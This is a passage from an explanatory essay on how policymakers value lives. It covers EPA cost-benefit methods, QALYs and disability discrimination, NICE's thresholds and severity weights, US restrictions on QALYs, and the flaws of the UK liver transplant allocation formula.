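*net benefit = (deaths prevented × value of each) + other benefits − costs*

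Leaving the deaths out of the total has the same effect as valuing each at zero if officials follow the total, but they could instead weigh the deaths separately. The environmental lawyer Richard Revesz said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that harms without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one.

To weigh deaths separately, officials need an estimate of how many there will be, and the turbine analysis doesn't contain one. EPA could have estimated the number of deaths without putting a price on lives. *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that EPA projected its 2024 limit on fine particles would prevent 4,500 early deaths, with net benefits of up to $46 billion and a return of up to $77 for each dollar spent. Those figures imply costs of around $600 million, or roughly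 $135,000 for each early death prevented. Someone who thinks it indecent to price a life can still use the cost per death prevented to judge whether the limit is worth having.

Neither side of the dispute over risk supports leaving out the deaths. If EPA judges ex ante, it would have to show that cheaper power is worth the added danger to the people exposed, which requires estimating that danger. It would also have to look beyond the average risk, because children, old people, people with heart or lung disease and people who live beside polluting plants face higher risks. If EPA judges ex post, it would have to consider the people who will die, which requires a rough idea of how many there are and what they lose.

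The decision did not abolish legal limits on pollution. Bracewell (2026) reports that Jeff Holmstead, a former head of EPA's air office, told NPR that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that no particular method is legally enforceable. In Random Lengths News' *When Lives Don't Count* (2026), a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice objected that EPA had given the public no chance to comment on the change.

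The 2024 limit on fine particles was still in force in November 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* that a federal appeals court upheld it in June and that another court ordered EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet it. According to EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a July correction to the turbine rule fixed technical and typographical errors. Economists outside the agency still price the health effects of its decisions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published on 3 November, estimates that losing standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion in harm from air pollution.

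## Quality-adjusted life years and disability

EPA's standard value counts preventing any death the same, whatever the victim's state of health, whereas QALYs give less weight to years lived in poorer health. In programme B, each patient would live 30 more years at a weight of 0.6, so the fund counts 18 QALYs for saving each one. It would count 30 for saving someone who would live those years in full health. B totals 36 QALYs and ranks last. If its two patients had no disability, it would total 60 and rank first, even though each patient would gain the same 30 years.

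*How to avoid unfair discrimination against disabled patients in healthcare resource allocation* describes this as a higher cost-effectiveness hurdle for disabled patients. Suppose a health service pays up to £30,000 per QALY and B's treatment costs £750,000 per patient. The service would pay to save a patient without a disability, at £25,000 per QALY, but not a disabled patient, at about £41,700 per QALY. In *The Math of a Life*, the disabled writer thesteveway objects that somebody has "already decided what a year of my life is worth".

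The health economist Joshua Cohen told Managed Healthcare Executive that critics misunderstand the QALY, which measures the value of restoring someone to health. That describes many treatments well. If a treatment cured the disability in B, it would raise each patient's weight from 0.6 to 1 and gain 12 QALYs per patient over 30 years. A lower starting weight would make that gain larger. But B saves its patients' lives without changing their disability, so the lower weight reduces the value assigned to keeping them alive.

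Health services rarely compare two named patients in this way. They usually decide whether to fund a treatment for everyone with a certain condition, so the problem is greatest for conditions that both disable people and shorten their lives. The rule does not refer to disability and applies the same weights to everybody, so if it discriminates, it does so indirectly. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as putting a group at a disadvantage that is disproportionate to the benefits for others. Whether QALYs discriminate in this sense therefore depends on whether the health that other people gain justifies what B's patients lose.

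### Where the weights come from

The EQ-5D, the questionnaire Helen answered in the first section, has five questions. The older version offers three answers to each, from no problems to extreme problems, and so distinguishes 243 states of health. The newer version offers five and distinguishes 3,125. As NICE explains, a mathematical model called a value set converts each combination of answers into a single weight.

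To build a value set, researchers ask members of the public to imagine some of these states. In one common method, the time trade-off, a respondent considers living for ten years in a given state and then dying, and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If she answers six, the weight is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Researchers average the answers and use them to estimate weights for the states nobody valued directly.

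A respondent who answers six years out of ten has said that she would give up four years of her own life to avoid the health state. Her answer concerns only her own life, but the health service treats a disabled stranger's life as worth less when it multiplies her answer by the years the stranger would gain.

People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than the public expects. Someone who imagines losing the use of her legs tends to think about the loss and the activities she would have to give up. A person who has used a wheelchair for years has usually found other ways to do things, and much of her day has nothing to do with her legs. The public may also know little about a condition, or be prejudiced against people who have it. But a patient's higher rating isn't always more accurate. She may have lowered her expectations, or be comparing herself with other patients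 rather than healthy people.

ISPOR's *Disability and Health State Utility Values* cites a review which found that most QALYs use the general population's ratings. The paper argues that asking a majority about a minority's experiences would make a study invalid, and that including some disabled people in a general sample doesn't solve the problem because non-disabled people outnumber them. The usual defence is that the public pays for health care and should therefore decide what to value. ISPOR replies that health care also aims to reduce inequalities. The defence is also a weak reason to trust the public's estimates, since people don't learn what using a wheelchair is like by paying for one.

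The paper on the higher hurdle proposes asking the people a treatment is for to rate their own health. If B's patients rate theirs at 0.85, B's total rises to 51, ahead of both C and A. But a treatment that cured their disability would then gain only 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 QALYs per patient, instead of 12. As long as a health service uses the same weight for both purposes, giving more priority to keeping disabled people alive means giving less to treating their disabilities.

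### Double jeopardy

The philosopher John Harris argued in 1987 that QALYs expose disabled people to double jeopardy, an objection that would apply even with better weights. Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs in a car crash and later develops heart failure. If a hospital gives the only available heart to someone else because her quality of life is lower, the crash has harmed her twice, first by taking the use of her legs and then by taking her chance of treatment.

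In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) describes Harris as holding that the value of a life depends on how much the person living it wants to go on, not on its length or quality. Each of us wants the longest and best life we can have, and the best chance of getting it. On this view, people who want equally to live therefore have equal claims to be saved, however different their lives will be. Harris holds this without denying that disability is bad for people.

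Savulescu gives an example of what worries Harris. Only about a third of children who need a heart transplant receive one. A 2024 study of major American centres found just 26 patients with Down's syndrome on the waiting list between 1992 and 2020, although their outcomes were comparable to those of other children. Doctors may have produced this pattern without calculating any QALYs, but a hospital that did calculate them could justify it by giving life with Down's syndrome a lower weight.

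In a 1995 reply to Harris, Peter Singer and three colleagues asked what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be disabled. Suppose one treatment can give either of two patients 30 more years, one in full health and the other at a quality weight of 0.6, and the chooser has an equal chance of being either patient.

| Rule | Her chance of survival | Her expected QALYs |
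|---|---|---|
| Save the patient without a disability | 1/2 | 15 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 12 |
| Save the disabled patient | 1/2 | 9 |

An impartial person's chance of survival is the same under every rule, so she may as well pick the one that gives her the best life if she survives. On this view, the disabled patient suffers two misfortunes, but the second isn't an injustice, because an impartial person would have agreed to the rule that caused it.

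The argument works only if the chooser accepts the weight of 0.6. If she thinks life with the disability is nearly as good as life without it, she gains almost nothing by favouring the other patient. As with other imagined agreements, real disabled patients never had the chooser's chances. The reasoning also applies to anything that improves a life. If rich people's lives tend to go better than poor people's, the same chooser would want hospitals to save the rich first. Singer and his colleagues could answer that a health service should concern itself only with health. But the chooser is thinking of her own interests, which include more than her health, so that restriction has to come from some other moral principle.

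Harris's position has its own problems, because it excludes much more than disability weights. He thinks differences in people's remaining life shouldn't affect their claims until they have had a "fair innings" of about 70 years. Savulescu points out that babies with trisomy 18, a condition that causes profound intellectual disability and usually death in childhood, would then have the same claim to a heart as any other baby. The view also requires a coin toss between saving one person and saving five. In a survey by Savulescu and his colleagues, only 2 of 109 people wanted to toss the coin. The fund would also have to toss a coin between A and B.

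A critic of the QALY can argue for ignoring disability without rejecting all aggregation. The critic can accept a health fund that counts lives, and even years, but object when it counts a disabled person's year as 0.6 of someone else's.

### The equal-value life year

The equal-value life year follows this more limited approach. It gives every added year of life the same weight, whatever the patient's health, and counts improvements during the years she would have lived anyway just as the QALY does:

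*equal-value life years = years of life added × 1 + years she would have lived anyway × rise in her weight*

Helen's treatment gained her 3.02 QALYs. Under this measure, it gains her 3.08: 2 for her two added years, and 1.08 for the rise of 0.36 in her quality weight during the other three years. The difference is small because treatment leaves her in nearly full health, but it is large for B's patients, who are still disabled after treatment.

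| Programme | QALYs, public's weight of 0.6 | QALYs, patients' own weight of 0.85 | Equal-value life years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 36 | 51 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

B now ranks first, and its patients' disability no longer counts against them, but C still ranks above A. The person in A has no disability, so correcting the disability weight does not raise A's total. Enough mild ailments could also still outweigh B. With NICE's discounting, B falls to about 37 even when every added year counts as 1, and C ranks first again. The objection that QALYs undervalue disabled people is therefore separate from the objection that they let trivial benefits outweigh lives, and changing a metric to address one may not address the other.

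The equal-value life year also ignores differences in patients' quality of life during the years a treatment adds. PIPC, an American advocacy group that opposes QALYs, notes that the measure gives less value to treatments that improve those years. Suppose one drug gives a patient ten more years in constant pain and another gives her ten more years almost free of it. Both earn 10 equal-value life years, yet any patient would choose the second. With quality weights of 0.3 and 0.9, the drugs would earn 3 and 9 QALYs.

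Counting added years and better health separately can also produce odd totals that depend on whether a patient is saved and cured in one step or two. Saving one of B's patients adds 30 equal-value life years. If a surgeon cures her disability soon afterwards, the operation adds about another 12, because she was already expected to live those years. A single treatment that saved and cured her at once would add only 30, although she would end up with the same life.

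Equal weighting also doesn't help people whose disabilities shorten their lives. It counts 30 added years as less than 40, even if the disability explains the difference. The German constitutional court rejected the use of long-term life expectancy in triage for this reason. An allocator who wants to remove that disadvantage too would have to count lives instead of years, and would therefore treat a few extra months the same as several decades.

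The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, reports both measures. If the two agree, the choice of metric makes no difference. If a drug does much worse in QALYs than on the other measure, a reader can see that the disability weight may be responsible and decide whether to accept that weight.

### England in 2026

NICE still uses the QALY, but in April 2026 it began to apply a higher threshold, set by the government, of normally £25,000 to £35,000 for each QALY gained. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, and it expects the change to add three to five medicines or new uses a year. An early example is Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer that a NICE committee had rejected because of its price. Calatayud (2026) reports in *AstraZeneca-Brustkrebsmittel Enhertu wird nun auch in England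 bezahlt* that NICE and the company reached a deal after the methods changed under a drug-pricing agreement with the United States. About 1,000 patients a year can now receive the drug.

In November, the drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher thresholds (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That figure excludes the patients who lose other services, some of whom will be disabled. If existing NHS services produce a QALY for £15,000, as the UK health department assumes, other patients lose 2.3 QALYs for each one provided by a drug at the top of the new range. A higher threshold makes it easier for treatments for any group to qualify, but a life-extending treatment for people whose quality of life is rated 0.6 must still cost less per year of life added than one for people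 in full health.

NICE's severity weights come closer to the idea of priority for the worse off. Under rules that date from 2022, NICE estimates how many QALYs patients lose to their condition under current treatment, compared with other people of the same age and sex. It multiplies the benefit according to whichever measure of the loss gives the higher weight:

| QALYs lost | Share of expected QALYs lost | Weight on the benefit |
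|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | Less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

All three dying patients in A and B would qualify for the highest weight. A year at 0.6 then counts as 1.02, slightly more than an unweighted year in full health. But a year for a dying patient without a disability counts as 1.7, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Severity weights favour people who stand to lose a great deal, including disabled people in that position, but they don't correct for disability itself.

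NICE is also changing the weights in the QALY, which were based on data from the early 1990s. After a consultation in April and May, it confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt a new value set based on the five-answer questionnaire, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026). OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* predicts that life-extending treatments will do better on average under the new weights than treatments that improve quality of life.

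If the weight for a state of poor health rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an extra year in that state earns 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, while curing it completely for a year earns 0.4 instead of 0.5. The change may therefore help patients like those in B but disadvantage people who want relief from a disability. Before it decided, NICE tested the effects on health inequalities and on the number of treatments that qualify for severity weights. It promised to offset any negative effects by promoting the flexibility its methods already allow, which leaves much to the judgement of its committees.

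### American law

The United States has restricted the metric instead of adjusting it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the health secretary from using QALYs or similar measures to decide coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people and some disabled people. The law on Medicare drug prices has a narrower rule, quoted by the kidney patients' association AAKP, that officials may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's.

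These rules leave gaps. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises the president and Congress, has pointed out that state Medicaid programmes were free to consult QALY-based assessments. Companies that manage drug benefits for insurers also use these assessments when negotiating prices.

In 2024 the health department tried to close part of the gap with a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The rule forbids them to deny or limit care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. It targets the discount in programme B, but an insurer could still use QALYs, for example, to compare two arthritis drugs that don't affect how long patients live.

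Several states challenged the 2024 regulations in *Texas v. Kennedy*, and the federal government settled with the states still in the case in September 2026. According to the disability newsletter sickofthis, the settlement voids the parts that defined disabled people's right to receive services in the "most integrated setting", meaning the community where possible. It doesn't declare Section 504 unconstitutional. The value-assessment rule is a separate provision, so it probably survives, but the reported terms don't confirm this. Even if it does, it will have little effect unless the government or private litigants enforce it.

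Congress could strengthen the ban through legislation. The Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act, which would apply Medicare's restriction to other federal programmes, passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but didn't become law. Representative Kat Cammack has since reintroduced it. In Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities*, two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, urge a House committee to consider it again. They argue that programmes could still control costs by rewarding treatments that work well and save money in the long run.

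That answer is incomplete, because some treatments work well and are still too expensive to fund for everyone. An official who may not use QALYs has to choose by some other standard, which may be harder to see. Savulescu says that British doctors in the pandemic believed it would be unlawful to allocate ventilators by age, and used "frailty" instead. He regards frailty as a stand-in for a patient's chance of survival, remaining years and quality of life, the same factors that go into a QALY. Banning a metric doesn't guarantee that disabled patients will do better under its replacement.

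### Whether disabled patients lose out in practice

In a 2019 report on QALYs and the devaluation of disabled people's lives, the National Council on Disability called for restrictions on the use of QALYs. It argued that QALYs place a lower value on treatments that extend the lives of people with disabilities and chronic illnesses, and it found enough evidence of discriminatory effects "to warrant concern".

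By contrast, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, published in *Value in Health*, that QALYs "do not appear to inherently disadvantage" disabled patients in the situations they examined. They first compared the QALYs that disabled and non-disabled patients would gain in five imaginary scenarios with different effects on survival and quality of life. They then searched a registry of cost-effectiveness analyses at Tufts University for published results on selected chronic diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11 analyses they matched to their scenarios, the result favoured the disabled patients.

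Both conclusions can be right. For example, suppose two patients have the same illness, but one also has a disability and starts at a quality weight of 0.6, while the other starts at 0.9.

| Effect of the treatment | Disabled patient gains | Other patient gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of life, health unchanged | 6 QALYs | 9 QALYs |
| Health rises to 0.95 for ten years | 3.5 QALYs | 0.5 QALYs |
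| Health rises by 0.05 for ten years | 0.5 QALYs | 0.5 QALYs |

The council is concerned with treatments that extend life without removing a disability. Treatments for arthritis, diabetes and kidney disease can often slow or relieve the disability these diseases cause, so more disabled patients may have more to gain. Eleven analyses of a few selected diseases can refute the claim that QALYs always work against disabled people, but they can't show how often QALYs do so across medicine. They also provide little evidence about people whose permanent disability is unrelated to the illness that threatens their lives.

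Ma and colleagues count a result as favourable if the disabled group gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or gained health while costs fell. A treatment can have a low cost per QALY because it saves money on care, even if disabled patients gain less health from it than others do. The nine favourable results therefore can't all be counted as cases in which disabled patients gained more QALYs.

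In theoretical work, Ma and colleagues found that differences between the groups came from changes in health and length of life, not from a systematic bias. Few critics would dispute this. Critics object instead that a permanent disability reduces total quality-adjusted life years even when the calculation is correct, so checking the calculation cannot answer this objection.

*The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* provides evidence from Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the kind of disease the council has in mind, which gradually takes away the ability to walk and shortens life. In the study's model, a hypothetical treatment that slowed the disease and delayed death was worth less than one that only slowed the disease. Several of the paper's authors worked for or advised Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells Duchenne treatments and would gain from a method that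 valued them more highly. However, the result follows from how such models treat added years.

Suppose a health service values a QALY at £30,000, and a patient who can no longer walk has a quality weight of 0.3 and needs care that costs £20,000 a year. Each extra year of her life counts as a benefit of £9,000 and a cost of £20,000, so a drug that kept her alive would look worse the longer it worked, even if the company gave it away. If the service used equal-value life years, each year would count as £30,000 and the free drug would pass. But if her care cost £40,000 a year, the drug would fail even then. The service would be refusing to keep her alive because of what her ordinary care costs, which gives disabled people with high care needs a reason to object to the calculation even when it counts their years equally.

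## A formula that allocates livers

Unlike most committees that use QALYs, the United Kingdom's liver transplant service has to choose between named patients each time somebody donates a liver. Since March 2018, it has ranked most adult patients by a formula. The formula gives each patient a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer she would live with that liver than without a transplant, with no adjustment for quality of life. The formula is an automated allocator, meaning a formula or computer model whose output in practice determines who receives something scarce.

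Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), describe the system that benefit-based offering replaced. Each transplant centre received the livers donated in its own zone and offered them to the patients it thought needed them most, so a patient's chances depended partly on where she lived.

### Who gets an offer

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, uses the score for one stage of a longer procedure. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules, in effect since 3 October 2025. Livers from donors whose brains have died go first to super-urgent patients, who would otherwise die within hours or days, and then to a few other priority groups, including patients with a childhood liver cancer and people who also need another organ. Livers from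 donors whose hearts have stopped go to a local transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

One rule resolves a real version of Taurek's drug case. Surgeons can divide a liver from a fairly young, healthy donor, giving the smaller part to a child and the larger part to an adult. Unless someone in certain higher-priority groups is waiting, they must offer such a liver for splitting, and they must split it if there is a suitable child, even if another adult needs the whole organ. The rule favours helping two people over helping one, without comparing how long any of them would live.

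For the remaining adults and larger children, a computer first picks one of two lists at random. 90% of the time, it picks the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by the score. The other 10% of the time, it picks the list of patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, for whom predicted survival is a poor guide to need. These patients are ranked by waiting time. The 10% reflects their share of new registrations, so the draw resembles a proportional lottery between the two groups.

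If the draw selects the scored list, the computer removes patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies the blood-group rules and ranks the rest by score. It calculates scores to five decimal places and breaks any tie by registration number. The highest-ranked patient's centre then has 45 minutes to respond to the offer. If the surgeon declines the liver on the patient's behalf, the offer passes to the next patient.

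The score has therefore directly decided only a little over a third of British liver transplants from dead donors. Between March 2018 and September 2025, British centres carried out 6,623 of these transplants. Patients ranked by score received 2,389 of the livers, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

The original formula used seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient, as Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) note in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The 2025 policy lists six facts about the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes. It lists 16 about the recipient, including age, type of disease, blood tests of liver and kidney function and, for cancer patients, the number and size of tumours.

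The list doesn't show how much each fact matters. The type of donor currently has no effect, because the score covers only donors whose brains have died. The policy still lists whether the patient is in hospital, although in May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant set its effect to zero for patients without cancer.

Statisticians used national records to build two models. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long she would survive after a transplant. A survival model of this kind gives the probability that she will still be alive on each future day. Adding up those probabilities over five years, or 1,826 days, gives the number of days she can expect to live within that period. The score is the difference between the two results:

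*need = expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant*

*utility = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver*

*Transplant Benefit Score = utility − need*

Confusingly, a lower "need" figure means the patient needs a liver more urgently. If she can expect to live 300 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, her score is the difference, 1,300.

When a liver can go to only one person, offering it to the patient with the highest score produces the largest predicted total of days of life. It also meets the strongest individual claim, if days of life measure the strength of claims, so someone who opposes adding up benefits across people could accept the ranking. In the three programmes, the score would rank the dying patients in A and B equally, because each would gain the full five years and their prospects after that would not affect the score.

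### The younger patient's later years

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers as saying they stopped at five years because data for that period "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. A simplified example shows why the choice matters. Suppose an older patient would live one year without a transplant and 15 years with one, while a younger patient would live three years without one and 40 with one.

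| Period counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | Older |
| 10 years | 10 − 1 = 9 years | 10 − 3 = 7 years | Older |
| 17 years | 15 − 1 = 14 years | 17 − 3 = 14 years | Tie |
| Whole life | 15 − 1 = 14 years | 40 − 3 = 37 years | Younger |

Over a whole life the younger patient would gain 23 years more than the older one, but over five years she gains two years less. Her longer survival without a transplant counts against her, and nearly all of her extra survival with one comes after the five years end. The gap is the same over ten years. She comes out ahead only when the period extends well beyond the older patient's death. With real patients the change would be more gradual, because some would die earlier and some later than average.

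In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that a five-year cap underestimates what younger patients gain, and that young adults, unlike children, have to compete directly with everyone else (quoted in Narayanan and colleagues).

In 2024 the five researchers who wrote the *Implausible algorithm output* letter measured the effect with four others. They calculated scores from the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh and from representative synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over had nearly twice the median score of those aged 25 to 49, although both groups had the same median severity of disease on a standard British scale.

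| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days between old and young patients, while predicted survival without one differs by almost 600. Their ranking therefore depends almost entirely on who would die sooner without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues make the same point about patients generally. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so nearly everyone's expected survival with a transplant is close to four and a half years. As a result, the score has mostly measured urgency, though it was designed to combine urgency with benefit.

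In the Edinburgh study, some older patients could reach a score likely to bring a liver offer before they were ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients had to be extremely ill to reach that score. Palak Trivedi, a consultant in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The study supports the claim that younger patients are at a strong disadvantage, but not that it is impossible for them to get priority. agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

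There is still a serious argument for ranking the older patient first. More livers will arrive, and in the example the younger patient can wait three years, while the older patient can't wait much more than a year. If each gets a liver in time, both live. This argument fails if new, more urgent patients keep being ranked ahead of the younger patient, or if waiting does her lasting damage. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, includes the account of someone who waited over three years, became too ill to work and received a transplant at 39. A formula that counts only days alive would record no loss from those years.

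### Deaths on the waiting list

In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. Allen and colleagues describe a simulation that tested ranking patients by predicted survival without a transplant, by predicted survival after one, or by the difference between the two. Researchers took records of patients that the models had not used before and worked out who would have received each liver under each rule. They then compared deaths on the list and years of life across the three rules and with what had actually happened. Ranking by the difference gave the best results. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* likewise reports that this rule reduced deaths on the list and maximised years of life across the population of patients.

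A simulation of this kind depends on the predictions it is testing, so the results after 2018 are better evidence. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplants did not worsen. A larger share of donated livers went to older patients and a smaller share to younger ones, but death rates became equal across ages, which suggests that the old system had served older patients badly.

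Later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, though the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time. Even the early improvement may not be due to the score, because livers became available nationally on the same day the ranking changed. Sending livers to the most urgent patients anywhere in the country could have saved lives even with a much simpler formula.

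### When cancer appeared to prolong life

In the first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. Attia and colleagues report that they were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. To find out why, the researchers simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added cancer and changed nothing else. The formula predicted that the same patients would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer than if they did not. The relative effect was 2.08 for a small cancer and 1.49 for a large one, where 1 would mean no effect.

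Suppose a patient is predicted to live 1,600 days with a transplant and 500 without one. Her score is the difference, 1,100. If a cancer diagnosis raises her predicted survival without a transplant to 1,000 days, her score drops to 600, and she loses her place to people who are less ill.

Narayanan and colleagues offer a likely explanation. The developers fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, and those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the absurdity appeared only when someone compared their predictions for the same patient. The formula was built from standard regression models that experts can inspect, so neither secrecy nor unusual computing methods explain why the problem went unnoticed.

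The Lancet published replies. According to a reader's comment below Narayanan and colleagues' article, Raj and colleagues answered that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen her life. NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the formula's estimates in October 2022, which Narayanan and colleagues say corrected the bias. In April 2025, PSC Support and the other groups were still asking whether the update had worked.

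### A wrong prediction, a poor stand-in and a disputed aim

In the cancer case, the formula wrongly predicted how long patients would live without a transplant. Researchers can detect this kind of error by comparing predictions with patients' actual outcomes, or by running implausible cases through the formula, and they can correct it without settling any moral question.

The five-year limit could cause trouble even if every prediction were perfect. In the simplified example, the older patient does gain four years within the period and the younger one gains two. But if the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, survival over five years is a poor stand-in for survival over a lifetime. Checking the predictions against five-year outcomes would not reveal this problem, because the predictions would be accurate.

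Narayanan and colleagues recommend a classic paper on this kind of mistake, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2019. American health systems used a program to pick out patients who needed extra care, with health care spending as its measure of need. But Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to treatment, so they had to be sicker to qualify for the same help. Even accurate predictions of spending could understate their need. Leaving race out of the inputs would not have corrected this, because the program would still have predicted spending instead of need.

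More data can't resolve a disagreement about what the liver formula should aim for. If the formula predicted everyone's remaining lifetime perfectly, it would put the younger patient far ahead, and an older patient would often come last even if she needed a liver urgently. People with disabilities that shorten their lives would also lose priority, and so, on average, would men and the poor, who die earlier than women and the rich. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could accept much of this because they want hospitals to minimise the years of life lost. The German constitutional court's reasons for rejecting long-term life expectancy in triage would count against such a formula.

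The aim of allocation also affects which other inputs seem acceptable. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* identifies greater benefit from scarce livers as the main advantage of predicting patients' behaviour. If only years of life matter, a prediction that a patient will stop taking her medicines is as relevant as a blood test. But someone who thinks patients have equal claims to rescue will want a reason for counting that prediction at all.

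The disadvantage to younger patients could involve any of these faults. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. For example, patients who receive a liver leave the waiting list, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without it. If the predictions are right and the aim is to gain years of life, the fault is the five-year limit. If the aim is to prevent deaths on the list, favouring people who will die sooner may not be a fault, although one can still object to that aim. The working group wanted both fewer deaths and longer survival, and did not have to say which mattered more as long as one formula seemed to achieve both.

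The proposed remedies would also correct different problems. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, adjusting the formula so that recipients' ages match what society considers fair, or removing age from the inputs, which is their least preferred option. Without age, an old and a young patient with the same test results would get the same score, but the formula would still not count the decades the younger one might gain beyond its five-year limit. PSC Support wants the formula to give more weight to years gained beyond that limit and to account for patients' quality of life while they wait. Counting quality of life during the wait could help people whose illness is miserable but progresses slowly, and it need not reduce the value of keeping disabled people alive, as the quality weights in a QALY can.

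Narayanan and colleagues also argue that automation favours utilitarian reasoning because other considerations are hard to put into numbers. Their argument is persuasive about the score, but the scheme around it includes a random draw, a waiting-time queue and fixed priority for certain groups, all of which officials programmed without difficulty. Agreeing on these rules was harder, and Narayanan and colleagues are right that a calculation can let people avoid that discussion. In late 2025, after the scheme's formal review, NHS Blood and Transplant staff were still helping to work out what needed to change. The October 2025 policy changed the rules on splitting livers and on how many offers a centre may hold, but kept the five-year limit.

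### Getting onto the list

Patients can't receive a score until doctors put them on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026) bases the criteria for adults largely on expected outcomes, but accepts that a smaller chance of long-term success may be well worthwhile for some children. Since 2011, a National Appeals Panel has considered people who don't meet the criteria. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except that the centre making the appeal can't vote, and four votes approve an appeal. The panel can admit someone who has a better than even chance of living five years after a transplant and a more than 9% risk of dying within a year without one. It can also admit someone whose quality of life is very poor despite treatment and should improve with a new liver.

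Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals. It approved 128 (86%) and declined 19, and doctors withdrew the other two. It approved 93% of super-urgent appeals for adults and 80% of the rest. Of 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 received a transplant. Of those 95, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% of adults having a routine first transplant.

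These results show that the ordinary criteria excluded people whom a transplant could help a great deal, but not that the panel judges better than the criteria. The patients were mostly young, with a median age of 39, and their doctors had chosen which cases to put forward. We also don't know how the patients whose appeals failed would have done with a new liver. The panel heard about 15 cases a year, while roughly 1,200 people joined the list, so it could give each appeal more attention than anyone could give every offer.

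A successful appeal doesn't move a patient up the ranking, because everyone on the list is subject to the same allocation rules. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old whose case the Financial Times investigated in 2023, discovered that her doctors couldn't override her score and that she couldn't appeal against it. Staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand how it worked. The policy mentions arrangements for exceptional cases, but these evidently didn't help her. A later section discusses whether people have a right to contest such decisions. The panel's record shows at least that doctors can review exceptions to a national rule without abandoning it.

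### Children and donor hearts

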